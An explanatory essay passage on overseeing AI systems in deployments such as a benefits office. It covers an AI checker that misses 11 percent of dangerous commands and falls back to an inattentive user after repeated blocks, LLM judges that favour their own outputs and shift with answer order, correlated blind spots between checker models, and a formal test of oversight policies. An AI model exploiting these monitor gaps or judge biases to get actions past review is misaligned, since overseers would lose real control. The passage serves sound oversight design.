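An AI checker can examine every action, and in Anthropic's experiment its catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. It still missed 11 percent of clearly dangerous commands. After the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic's software goes back to asking the user, who by then may have paid little attention for hours.

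Checkers also have biases. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that models often changed their verdict when researchers swapped the order of two answers, and tended to favour longer answers. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, and ranking texts is different from blocking commands, so the results are a reason to test today's checkers but can't show how biased those checkers are.

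Two models from the same company may miss the same errors when one checks the other. A checker from a different developer might help, although models trained on similar data can still make the same mistakes. A deployer can test a checker with a mix of planted errors and harmless cases, as it would test its staff, and compare the results for different groups of affected people. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to important live systems.

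### Repair it, replace it or do without the system

Suppose a benefits office tests its reviewers and finds that they make decisions worse or miss most of the serious errors. The office should fix the review process if it controls the cause, such as missing documents or managers who discourage overrides. If reviewers catch 30 percent of errors when they spend four minutes on a case and 80 percent when they spend ten, the office can give them ten minutes by hiring two and a half times as many reviewers or sending them fewer cases. It then has to test the reviewers again.

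If reviewers still fail under good conditions, the office could replace case-by-case review with other safeguards. This is most defensible when the AI is demonstrably better than its reviewers, an audit can find its typical errors, and the office can reverse them before they do lasting harm. The law may forbid this, as California's AB 1979 does for licensed work in health care. A deployer that can't legally replace review has to make it work or stop using the system for that task.

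Chatrath and colleagues offer a formal way to make the choice. An oversight policy, π, specifies when a person steps in. The deployer looks for the cheapest policy that satisfies

*R*(π) ≥ *Y*

where *R*(π) is the share of cases that the AI and the people together handle correctly, and *Y* is the required share. It then tests the chosen policy, without changing it, on cases that played no part in the choice. This matters because a policy can do well on the original cases by luck. If no policy the deployer has tried reaches *Y*, the evidence doesn't support using the system at that standard.

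Someone outside the team that wants to launch the system should set the target, *Y*, before the test. Otherwise the team can lower it until the system passes. An average can also hide a few disastrous errors, so Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on the risk of severe failures. Green would reject systems with an unjust purpose, whatever their score.

Doing without the AI isn't automatically safer, since people working alone make mistakes too. If caseworkers get 12 percent of claims wrong and the AI gets 8 percent wrong, rejecting the AI leaves four more people in every 100 with a wrong decision. That may still be the right choice if the caseworkers' mistakes are mostly small overpayments and the AI's are mostly false accusations of fraud. The office could also let the AI approve straightforward claims and leave every possible refusal to a caseworker who decides without seeing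 the AI's recommendation.
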